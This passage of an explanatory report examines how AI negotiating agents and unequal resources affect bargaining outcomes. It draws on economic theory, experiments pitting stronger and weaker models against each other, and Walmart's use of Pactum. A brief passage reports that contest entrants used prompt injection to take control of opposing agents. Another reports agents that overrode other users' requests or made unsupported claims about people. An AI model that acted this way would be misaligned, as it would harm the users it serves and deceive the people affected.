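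Delegates might also make threats more credible. If one side could truly bind itself to refuse anything below 80 per cent of the surplus, the other could do no better than accept the remaining 20. People can rarely bind themselves this way, because everyone knows they can change their minds. A delegate might be able to, if the other side could read its instructions and its owner could not alter them during the talks. If both sides used such delegates and their demands added up to more than the surplus, they would get no deal.

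### Learning the other side's limit

In these models, each side already knows the other's position, so a tool that estimates reservation values adds nothing. It becomes useful when costs are private, and which side it helps depends on the model's parameters.

Suppose the large state can make one final offer and doesn't know whether the ore costs the small state $80 million or $90 million, which are equally likely. An offer of $90 million always succeeds and gains the large state $20 million. An offer of $80 million gains $30 million but succeeds half the time, for an average of $15 million. The large state therefore offers $90 million, and a small state with low costs makes $10 million. If a tool reveals the true cost, the large state offers exactly that amount. Its average gain rises from $20 million to $25 million, and all of the increase comes from the small state.

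Now suppose the two possible costs are $80 million and $100 million. Without the tool, the large state does better by offering $80 million, for an average gain of $15 million, than by offering $100 million, for a certain gain of $10 million. Half the time, then, there is no deal. With the tool it always buys, and its average gain rises to $20 million. The small state only covers its costs either way, so it loses nothing, and the large state's extra gain comes entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed.

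Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such failures cannot always be avoided. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single item, who both care about their average gain in money. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, and either party may refuse to take part. Under those conditions, no set of rules can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money.

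A seller gains by exaggerating its costs, and a buyer gains by playing down its interest. Rules that make honesty worthwhile have to leave low-cost sellers and keen buyers enough profit that they don't pretend to have higher costs or less interest. Those profits would add up to more than the trades produce if every worthwhile trade went ahead, so some of those trades can't happen.

In the simplest case, each side knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 million and $120 million. The best possible rules then produce a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's costs by at least $15 million, a quarter of the range. In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. A small state with costs of $80 million would ask for about $88.3 million, a large state with a limit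 of $110 million would bid about $98.3 million, and they would settle near $93.3 million. If the small state's costs were $100 million, it would ask for about $101.7 million and there would be no sale, although a sale would have created $10 million in value.

The theorem also applies to an AI mediator that hears both sides' secrets. For any style of haggling, a mediator could ask both sides for their true figures in confidence, work out how each would have haggled, and announce the result. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that a mediator can match any bargaining procedure but can't beat a limit that applies to all of them. A party that would gain by misleading its opponent would gain just as much by misleading the mediator. A more intelligent mediator would not solve this, because it still couldn't rely on what the parties tell it.

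A subsidy could make every worthwhile sale happen, but it would have to be large. With the $60 million range, the mediator would have to put in at least $10 million on average, which is as much as the sales would be worth on average. A broker that maximises its own profit does worse than the best neutral rules, because it arranges a sale only when the buyer's figure is at least $30 million above the seller's. A neutral mediator should therefore not be funded by a cut of the deals.

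Mediators can still do a lot of good, because the theorem rules out only full efficiency and the losses are limited. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information prevents at most half of the possible gains. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a party's wealth has no effect on how much it values the item, and show that full efficiency is then sometimes possible.

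The problem arises only if the ranges overlap, so a more practical way round it is to narrow them until they don't. If everyone knows that the ore costs less than $90 million and is worth more than $100 million to the buyer, a mediator can propose $95 million and both sides will accept. Good sensemaking tools on both sides could narrow the ranges that far. So could a mediator with permission to inspect the mine's accounts, since it would not have to take the owner's word. The weaker side's best protection from a probing tool may therefore be to show its accounts to a neutral party before its opponent works out what they contain.

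### Handling more issues

In Nash's example of a deal with many parts, Bill and Jack have nine possessions between them and no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, so if they swap the two, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Nash's solution is a bigger trade, in which Bill gives the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

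Two parties can divide nine objects in 512 ways, which a patient person could check by hand, but a contract with twenty yes-or-no clauses has more than a million possible versions. The theory also gets harder quickly. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem to just two assets and already need three private numbers to describe each side.

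Someone who uses software to search for possible deals can choose which package to propose. If only Bill has such a tool, he could leave the ball out of Nash's package, so that he would gain 14 and Jack 4. Jack would still do better than with the simple swap of pen for book, and might happily sign without knowing that another package would have gained him 5.

### The price of an advantage

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that information can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to everyone together. In Hirshleifer's example, people own claims to next year's corn. Some claims pay out only if one event happens, say a wet year, and the rest only if it doesn't, say a dry year. Each person would have 200 units of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one. If only one person learns that the year will be wet, that person can sell their worthless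 dry-year claims at the old price, buy more wet-year claims and end up with 333 units. If everybody learns it at once, nobody will buy the worthless claims and everyone still gets 200 units, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

News benefits society when people hear it in time to change what they produce. For example, if only the large state has a forecast that the metal's price will double next year, it can lock in a ten-year contract at today's price, and the small state loses what the large state gains. If the small state has the forecast too, it can refuse those terms and start digging another shaft, and the world gets more metal.

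Hirshleifer concluded that people have reason to spend too much on private foresight, especially when they disagree. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to stage and produces $5 worth of useful knowledge about breeding. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will willingly share the cost. Two ministries that each trust their own forecasting system more than the other's could overspend in the same way. One mitigating incentive is that insiders who have already placed their bets profit from publicising what they know, because prices then move in their favour.

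Competition between negotiators can waste money even if both judge their tools correctly. Suppose two parties split a surplus of 40 evenly, and a tool that costs 5 shifts 10 from the other side to its owner. If both buy it, the shifts cancel out and each side ends up 5 worse off than if neither had bought it.

| | Party B doesn't buy | Party B buys |
|---|---|---|
| Party A doesn't buy | A 20, B 20 | A 10, B 25 |
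| Party A buys | A 25, B 10 | A 15, B 15 |

Each party is 5 better off buying the tool, whatever the other does. Yet if both buy, each ends up with 15 instead of 20, and only the vendor gains. If only one party can afford the tool, the total waste is smaller, but the other party is left with 10. Giving the poorer party the same tool would raise it to 15, which is fairer, but both parties would still be worse off than if neither had the tool.

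*Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) uses a similar argument to explain why banks hire so many highly trained people to value complicated securities. It compares them to a divorcing couple who both hire the most expensive lawyer in town. Either spouse would do badly if only the other had such a lawyer, but when both do, the settlement may be much the same as if both had hired cheaper lawyers.

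Banks also employ people who create value, for example by designing a deal that suits both sides. *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) compares them with traders, who win the bank a larger share of the existing value. In their model, firms bid up traders' pay, partly to keep them from working for the other side. The more traders the other side hires, the less a firm gains from employing people who create value. Something similar could happen with negotiating software, and customers could pay more for a tool that helps them get a larger share than for one that finds better deals.

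### A smaller share of something larger

Many tools will do both, which makes it harder to tell whether the other side has lost. In the earlier example, the two sides split a surplus of 40 equally. If one side's tool finds an arrangement that raises the surplus to 60, the other side gets less than its original 20 only if the tool's owner takes more than two thirds.

If the owner takes 60 per cent, the split is 36 to 24, and the other side is 4 better off despite its smaller share. If the owner takes 75 per cent, the split is 45 to 15, and the other side is 5 worse off. Even at 36 to 24, the other side could complain that with an equally good tool it might have got 30.

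The threshold depends on how much the tool adds to the surplus. If the surplus doubles to 80, the owner can take up to three quarters of it without leaving the other side worse off. If it rises only to 44, the limit is about 55 per cent. Tools that add a lot of surplus are therefore much safer for the weaker side than tools that mostly help their owners bargain harder.

It also matters whether the split was even to begin with. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the patient first proposer gets 69 per cent, slightly more than two thirds. But if that difference in patience was already there, the impatient side was already getting only 31 per cent, and the amount it receives rises from about 12.4 to 18.6 as the surplus grows from 40 to 60. When the surplus grows, even a large and unfair gap in bargaining power does no new harm unless the tool makes the split more unequal by enough to outweigh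 the growth.

A party may still reasonably care about its share. Two rival states might each worry about what the other will buy with its gains, and a split of 36 to 24 puts one of them 12 ahead when they had been level before. For a small mining country and a distant customer, the absolute gain is probably the better measure.

### When others refuse to deal

Having better information can also backfire. Suppose the small state is selling a whole mine that is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $200 million, depending on how much ore it holds. The large state has smelters nearby, so the mine is worth $40 million more to it in either case. The large state makes a single offer. If neither side knows how much ore there is, it offers the average, $150 million, and keeps the whole $40 million gain.

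Now suppose the small state has a survey tool that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large state knows this. After an encouraging survey, the small state would value the mine at $160 million and refuse anything less. To be sure of buying, the large state must offer $160 million, which costs it $10 million and leaves it a gain of $30 million. The small state makes $10 million on average without acting on the survey, since it would accept $160 million whatever the result. In Glode and colleagues' model, expertise deters low offers.

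If the small state's tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the large state must now offer $180 million to be sure of a sale, which cuts its gain to $10 million. It does better by offering $120 million, which the small state accepts only after a discouraging survey. The large state then gains $40 million half the time, or $20 million on average. The sale fails the other half of the time, and the small state gains nothing either way, so it is worse off than it would be with a mediocre tool.

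The limit on safe accuracy in this example is 70 per cent. In general, accuracy can exceed 50 per cent by no more than half the surplus divided by the difference between the two possible values, here 20 divided by 100. When the mine's value becomes more uncertain, the limit falls. If the mine might be worth $100 million or $300 million, the limit is 60 per cent, and a tool with 65 per cent accuracy that used to help its owner now causes sales to fail. Glode and colleagues think something like this happened in the financial crisis, when banks with many experts suddenly stopped trading with one another. The banks had built up the amount of expertise that suited calm markets, and could not reduce it quickly.

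All of this assumes that the buyer knows how good the tool is. If the large state did not know the tool existed, it would offer $150 million, and a small state with 80 per cent accuracy would accept only after a discouraging survey, making $15 million on average. So in this model the owner of a moderately good tool should advertise it and the owner of a very good one should hide it. If owners hide their tools, buyers who suspect this will start making low offers even to sellers who have none.

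The trap applies to knowledge about what the thing is worth to both sides, because a better-informed party's willingness to sell is then bad news for the buyer. The same suspicion could keep a government or laboratory from signing an agreement about AI with a rival that understands the technology better. A tool that only estimates the worst terms the opponent would accept doesn't have that effect, although it may make the opponent more guarded. A seller can often save the deal by showing the buyer its survey, but it can then no longer rely on knowing more to win its share of the gain.

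## What happens when stronger and weaker AI agents bargain?

Bargaining theory can explain how a better AI tool could win a better deal, but not how large the gain would be in practice. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure this gain by having AI agents with opposing interests negotiate with each other. When both models come from the same company, the side with the stronger model usually gets better terms. When they come from different companies, a highly capable model can do badly, and the user's instructions sometimes matter more than the model.

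### A market in an office

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a second-hand market for 69 volunteers among its San Francisco employees, in which copies of its model Claude did all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each volunteer for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings on the company's chat system, made offers and closed deals without checking with the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers met to hand over the goods.

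Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know that the models differed. Some participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions, so Anthropic could compare their results under the two models.

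Participants closed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down.

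If the model made no difference, price gaps this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time for sellers and 1.5 per cent for buyers. Anthropic warns that the price figures could be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better ones. The evidence that Opus made an item more likely to sell was weaker (p = 0.057).

The sums were small. A participant who made the average 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases would have been about $14 worse off with Haiku. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would come across as nice and not as a haggler. The result suits Anthropic's business because it sells the stronger model, though the random draw protects well against wishful thinking.

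The experiment had no group of employees who haggled for themselves, so it shows that Haiku users did worse than Opus users, but not that they did worse than they would have without AI. The person who sold the ruby for $35 may well have preferred the money.

### Did the weaker side notice?

Anthropic surveyed the participants before telling them which model they had used. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Opus users were more satisfied with their deals by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain that difference.

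An average near the middle of such a scale could hide unfair deals. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, for example, a Haiku user's cheap sales and expensive purchases would have pulled the ratings in opposite directions. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made, which was a better test. Of the 28 people who had used both models in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Some people may have noticed a difference, but the survey was too small to confirm it.

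Even so, these participants were unusually well placed to notice, because they could see four versions of their own trades. Outside an experiment, the ruby's owner would see only the $35 sale and never learn that another agent could have got $65. A trade ministry would examine a $95 million contract more carefully than an employee examines the sale of a soft toy, but it would also see only one version of the deal.

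### What a weaker model costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with larger purchases, in which nine models bargained over cars, electronic devices and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could within a budget, and the seller to make as much profit as possible without selling below cost.

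One experiment estimated the cost of having a weaker agent. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators tested, first bargained with a copy of itself. Each of three weaker models then replaced it on one side. Weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more. Weaker sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, received 14 per cent less.

Two per cent of a $20,000 car is $400, which most people would notice as a separate charge. The sellers' loss is more serious than it looks because their costs stay the same when the price falls. A dealer who buys something for $80 and sells it for $100 makes $20, but only $10.50 if the price falls by 9.5 per cent. Both percentages are rough. They come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so expensive properties affect the percentages far more than phones do.

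*When LLM Agents Negotiate* allows a similar comparison with newer models. A seller and a buyer bargain over how many units the buyer will order and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and the buyer can resell it for 60, but only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The researchers ran 9,840 of these negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one set, they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus. The 52 per cent figure is estimated from the gap of roughly 17 points that the researchers report between the two mixed pairings.

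| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9 per cent | 35.2 per cent |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | about 52 per cent | 37.9 per cent |

Upgrading to a stronger model helps either side, whichever model the other side uses. A buyer who upgrades gains about 10 points against a seller with a weak model but less than 3 against a seller with a strong one. If that pattern holds more widely, a better model would help a wealthy party most when the other party can't match it.

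A better tool for one side can also leave the other side with less than before. When only the buyer upgrades, the seller's share of the surplus falls from about 58 per cent to about 48. Models of GPT-5-mini's class wasted only about 4 per cent of the possible surplus when they bargained with copies of themselves, so even if a better agent recovered all of that, the seller would still end up with less. In the ore talks, where the surplus is $30 million, a loss of 10 percentage points would cost the seller about $3 million. Negotiations with more issues to trade could turn out differently, because a good agent would have more waste to eliminate.

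In both sets of simulations, a weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. When both sides start as copies of GPT-5.2, the seller loses about 14 points if it is downgraded, while the buyer loses 2.7 if it is downgraded. In Anthropic's office the two effects were almost equal, so the gap may depend on the setting. If it holds generally, it would be bad for countries that mostly sell raw materials, like the small state in the ore talks.

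### Errors that need no opponent

A weak agent can also hurt its user without being outplayed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the researchers told every agent to reject loss-making deals, but the lowest tier of models still accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent and the top tier never did. A seller would make such a loss if, for example, it agreed to supply 70 units for a total of 2,000 when they cost 2,100 to make.

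Zhu and colleagues saw similar failures. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and sold below cost in about 8 per cent. Buying agents overspent most often when budgets were small, so the users with the least money to spare faced the greatest risk. Other buying agents, whose budgets were above the retail price, revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than retail. In *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Smith quotes Pei, one of the researchers, who suggests using shopping agents only to search for information for now.

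Such errors are also the easiest to prevent. A few lines of ordinary code can multiply the quantity by the cost and block any contract that loses money, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends such an automatic check for weaker models. A small state would not need a frontier model for this. But the check stops only deals that are worse than no deal. In the ore talks, it would stop the small state from selling at $79 million but let it sell at $81 million, even though an even split would have brought $95 million.

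### A good model can be a poor bargainer

Paying for a stronger model is a less reliable strategy when the two sides use different companies' models. In the supply-chain experiment, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus when OpenAI's models bargained with copies of themselves, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' top models bargained with one another, swapping the buyer's and seller's models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did.

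Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the clearest case of a capable model that bargained badly. It was very good at finding efficient contracts: when it negotiated with copies of itself, the deals captured 98.7 per cent of the possible surplus. But as a seller facing another company's top model, it kept only 27 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer. General benchmarks do not measure this difference, so a small state that happened to choose the right company's model could do better than a large one that chose the model with the best benchmark scores.

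The experiment included no Claude models, and a company's next update can change how its models bargain. Letting the agents exchange only numbers also changed the results. The buyer's share in talks between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while with Google's two better models the split shifted towards the seller. So part of what looks like a company's bargaining style comes from the messages its models send with their offers.

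AI companies also choose how hard their agents should bargain. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relayed a Financial Times report in October that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side. The company with the best model may have decided against building a ruthless negotiator, even if some customers want one.

### What the user tells the agent

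In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the researchers told both agents each side's discount factor, which represents how patient that side is. The patience set in the prompts explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. The model's tier, the demand the buyer knew about and who went first together explained the other 10 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure does not show that patience matters nine times as much as everything else in real negotiations, because the discount factors tested ranged widely, from 0.9 down to 0.4. The figure also seems to come from negotiations in which both sides used the same model, so neither could have had the better one.

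Still, this kind of patience is free to set, and choosing the setting well raised what the user actually earned in the experiment. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling. But each agent was told the other's true discount factor, whereas a real opponent would have no reason to believe an agent's claim to be patient. If both sides choose a high setting, the effects largely cancel out and the talks take longer. Agents took an average of 3.39 rounds when both factors were 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9.

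Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had much less effect in Anthropic's office market. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could have been chance. Buyers who gave the same instruction saved nothing. However, participants chose their own bargaining style, and a sample of 69 people is too small to reveal a moderate effect.

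A much larger experiment did find that style matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people from over 40 countries competed by writing instructions for agents that bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The final count was 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, but the detailed results here come from an earlier version of the study with slightly fewer of both. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in *PNAS* in June.

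The researchers used an AI model to rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents, which asked more questions and expressed more thanks, scored higher overall because they reached agreement more often, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they scored lower than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but their conversations were longer and more often ended without a deal. The researchers did not assign the styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

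These results suggest that the best negotiating style depends on what happens if the talks fail. A party with a good alternative to a deal, like the large state in the ore talks, can risk instructing its agent to push hard, even if the agent sometimes gets nothing. The same instructions would be too dangerous for the small state.

Some entrants used tactics with no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which a message includes text meant to take control of the agent reading it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such tactics also affected who did well. Writing and defending against them takes technical skill that a diplomat is unlikely to have.

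Giving everyone the same model would not remove differences like these. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) ran an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises their finding that outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with one another directly. Imas, Lee and Misra had thought outcomes might vary less, since a shared model could make everyone bargain alike. Anthropic notes that results varied with the writers' demographic characteristics and how they wrote their instructions.

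Anthropic's own follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), again found that the choice of model had a larger effect than the instructions on how well agents negotiated. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

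The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic varied the instructions of ordinary users, who had a few minutes and no particular reason to try hard. Vaccaro's entrants competed for prizes and had five days with a practice system before the final round. In the supply-chain experiment, the instructions changed the agent's goal, since an impatient agent values a quick deal more. Careful instructions or a different goal can change the outcome a lot, even though a casual request to bargain hard probably has little effect.

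An agent also needs information about what its user wants. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but found that the markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how the agents traded. In the first market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. A ministry whose officials wrote a detailed brief would avoid most such mistakes, whichever model it used.

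### Having an advantage and using it

Incumbents often enter negotiations with good information and other options. If they delegate to AI agents, those agents must turn these advantages into better terms, and several experiments suggest that agents have been surprisingly bad at this.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A good negotiator could use such a list to give way on terms it cares little about and demand something valuable in return. The researchers scored each result from 0, for terms no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal.

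When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of the expected gain. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much. The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, but then tended to offer the other side what it wanted without getting much back.

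Sellers were especially accommodating, which may partly explain why weak sellers did so badly in the other simulations. The first price named was a much better guide to the final price than how much price mattered to either agent. Making agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer did not make deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

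A large state with an excellent sensemaking tool may therefore gain nothing from learning the other side's priorities if it then hands the talks to a delegate. However, Cosentino and colleagues gave agents only the other side's priorities, not its reservation value, which would take much less strategy to exploit. They also tested only two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and a human negotiator might have made better use of the same information.

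Agents can also ignore bargaining power they know about. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the same position typically settled at $230,000. The researchers told AI agents that one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative and more or less time pressure. When the agents also had background about the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six combinations, even when the seller had every advantage.

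If delegates really worked this way, incumbents who delegated would lose the benefit of their stronger position. That behavior seems unlikely to last. Shah and colleagues concluded that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but they tested four small OpenAI models, each only against copies of itself. The supply-chain agents, most of which were newer models, responded strongly when they learned which side was more patient.

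Having more money can be a disadvantage if the buyer's agent knows about it. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. The agents often stopped bargaining once the price was within budget. A rich user can avoid this by giving the agent a lower limit.

### What can money buy?

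A company's stronger model is the easiest advantage to buy, and the easiest for the other side to match while both models are on general sale. On a $95 million contract, the price difference between a company's best and cheapest models is trivial for either government. But a person selling a bicycle might reasonably decide that the better model isn't worth paying for, and would probably never find out how much money that decision lost them.

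Wealth may help more with choosing and instructing a model than with getting access to one. No leaderboard shows which company's model is best at selling ore, or how patient it should appear. A party could find out by simulating the negotiation thousands of times with different models and instructions, much as the researchers did. A large firm can employ people to do this before every major contract, while a small ministry may have nobody who can.

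A wealthy party could also commission an agent built for one kind of bargaining. The later summary of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, compares 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The custom agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People playing among themselves gained about as much as language models playing among themselves. Such custom agents suit games with fixed rules, but it is less clear that anyone could build one to negotiate a treaty.

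Hiring excellent human negotiators may give less of an advantage than it used to. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on business-school negotiation cases, using 167 human sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between AI agents. It found that leading models performed at the level of MBA students. This supports the hope that small delegations could gain more from a good agent than large delegations would.

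None of these experiments gave one side more money to spend on AI as it chose, which would be the most direct test of whether AI favours the richer side. The best models in the main comparisons, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Newer tests include a tournament among five leading models, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (5 December 2026), but Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

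Even if everyone had equally good agents, the group could still get poor results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Agents that shared a budget did better with a named team leader and clearly stated priorities. Sharing a food order is much friendlier than haggling over ore, so the study is only modest evidence about negotiation. Still, it gives parties who could agree on a neutral mediator some reason to prefer one to separate agents.

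## What do unequal resources do in real negotiations?

The effect of better AI is harder to isolate in real negotiations than in experiments, where researchers can upgrade one side's model and change nothing else. In real negotiations, the side with the better software usually also has more money, more staff and more people willing to deal with it. Walmart's negotiations with its suppliers, the best-known commercial case, clearly have this problem.

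### Walmart's negotiating software

Walmart uses negotiation software from Pactum. It first used the software for things its stores need but don't sell, such as office supplies and shopping carts, according to CWI's *Negotiating with a robot*. Pactum's sales page, *Capture savings your team could never reach*, describes how the current version works.

The buyer controls the set-up. It uploads a list of suppliers with their contact details, current terms and past sales. It decides what to ask for, what limits the software must keep to, and which cases a person must handle. The software estimates the savings before talks begin, then contacts all the suppliers at once.

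The supplier receives an offer, often with several options, and can make a counter-offer. In one of Pactum's illustrations, the buyer pays a supplier 30 days after the invoice, and the software proposes three ways to extend that period. The supplier accepts 75 days in return for an invitation to all the buyer's tenders. In another, the supplier responds to a request for a 2 per cent year-end discount by offering 1.5 per cent, which the software accepts because it is within the buyer's range. The supplier presumably can't see that range, so it never learns whether 1 per cent would have been enough. If a supplier declines, the buyer can approach it again with one click.

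Longer payment terms are in effect a loan from the supplier to the buyer. A supplier with sales of $200,000 a year that waits an extra 45 days is lending about $25,000. If it borrows at 10 per cent, this costs it about $2,500 a year, while a large buyer that borrows at 5 per cent saves only half as much. By themselves, longer terms therefore shrink the combined surplus, and the supplier gains only if it gets something valuable in return. Early payment in exchange for a discount increases the surplus, because cash is worth more to the supplier than to the buyer. Pactum's software negotiates both kinds of deal.

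Walmart's three-month pilot covered 89 suppliers. The company aimed to reach agreement with 20 per cent of them and did so with 64 per cent, according to a blog by the packaging vendor Packative that summarises a 2022 Harvard Business Review account. By January 2023 the software could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* relays Pactum's statement that it reached agreement with 68 per cent of suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 3 per cent. Packative adds that payment periods grew by an average of 35 days.

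Walmart has since given the software more autonomy. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) report that Walmart's AI negotiates restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. In *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, Pactum now claims more than 50 large companies as clients, with combined purchasing of $55 billion. Its agents for supplier-wide campaigns have run over 50,000 negotiations and won more than $21 million in discounts. That averages only about $420 per negotiation, although many of the negotiations were about payment dates, not discounts.

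### How did the suppliers do?

About 75 per cent of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Pactum reports 82 per cent for a later campaign on payment terms. An interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) reports 80 per cent, and that these suppliers thought the outcome fair.

These opinions, which Pactum has an interest in publicising, are weak evidence about profits. A supplier can prefer a chatbot that answers at midnight and still concede more to it than a busy human buyer would have asked for. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people whose weaker agents got worse prices rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did.

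Some suppliers may be better off. Procurement Magazine points out that large companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers, because they lack the staff. A small firm short of cash could now get early payment that nobody had offered it before. But small firms were also spared requests for discounts when large buyers didn't negotiate with them. The software makes it worthwhile for a large buyer to pursue thousands of small concessions that used to cost more in staff time than they would bring in. If the 3 per cent all came off the price, a supplier that used to keep $8 of every $100 in sales would keep $5.

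The savings figures also don't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the buyer's bargaining power. Pactum's named clients include Honeywell, Linde and Coupang, whose suppliers badly want to keep their business. A corner shop using the same software might win no concessions from its wholesaler. A fair test would give the software to some large buyers and some small ones, and compare each group with similar buyers that negotiated without it.

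Suppliers' tools appear to be worse than retailers'. Souza (2026), in *The Supply Side*, reported on a webinar in which people who work with consumer brands said the brands were well behind retailers. One speaker said that retailers' buyers immediately see changes in sales or missed deliveries, while most brands find out weeks later. The speakers probably hope to sell services to those brands, so they have a reason to emphasize the gap.

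Some retailers are also getting software that comes close to estimating a supplier's reservation value, the lowest price it would accept. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, which works out what the retailer should pay for each product from the costs of materials, labour, transport and packaging, plus the margin a supplier would accept. Duvo.ai's chief executive says retailers don't have enough people to spend an hour researching every product, so until recently many suppliers could count on the buyer not knowing their lowest price.

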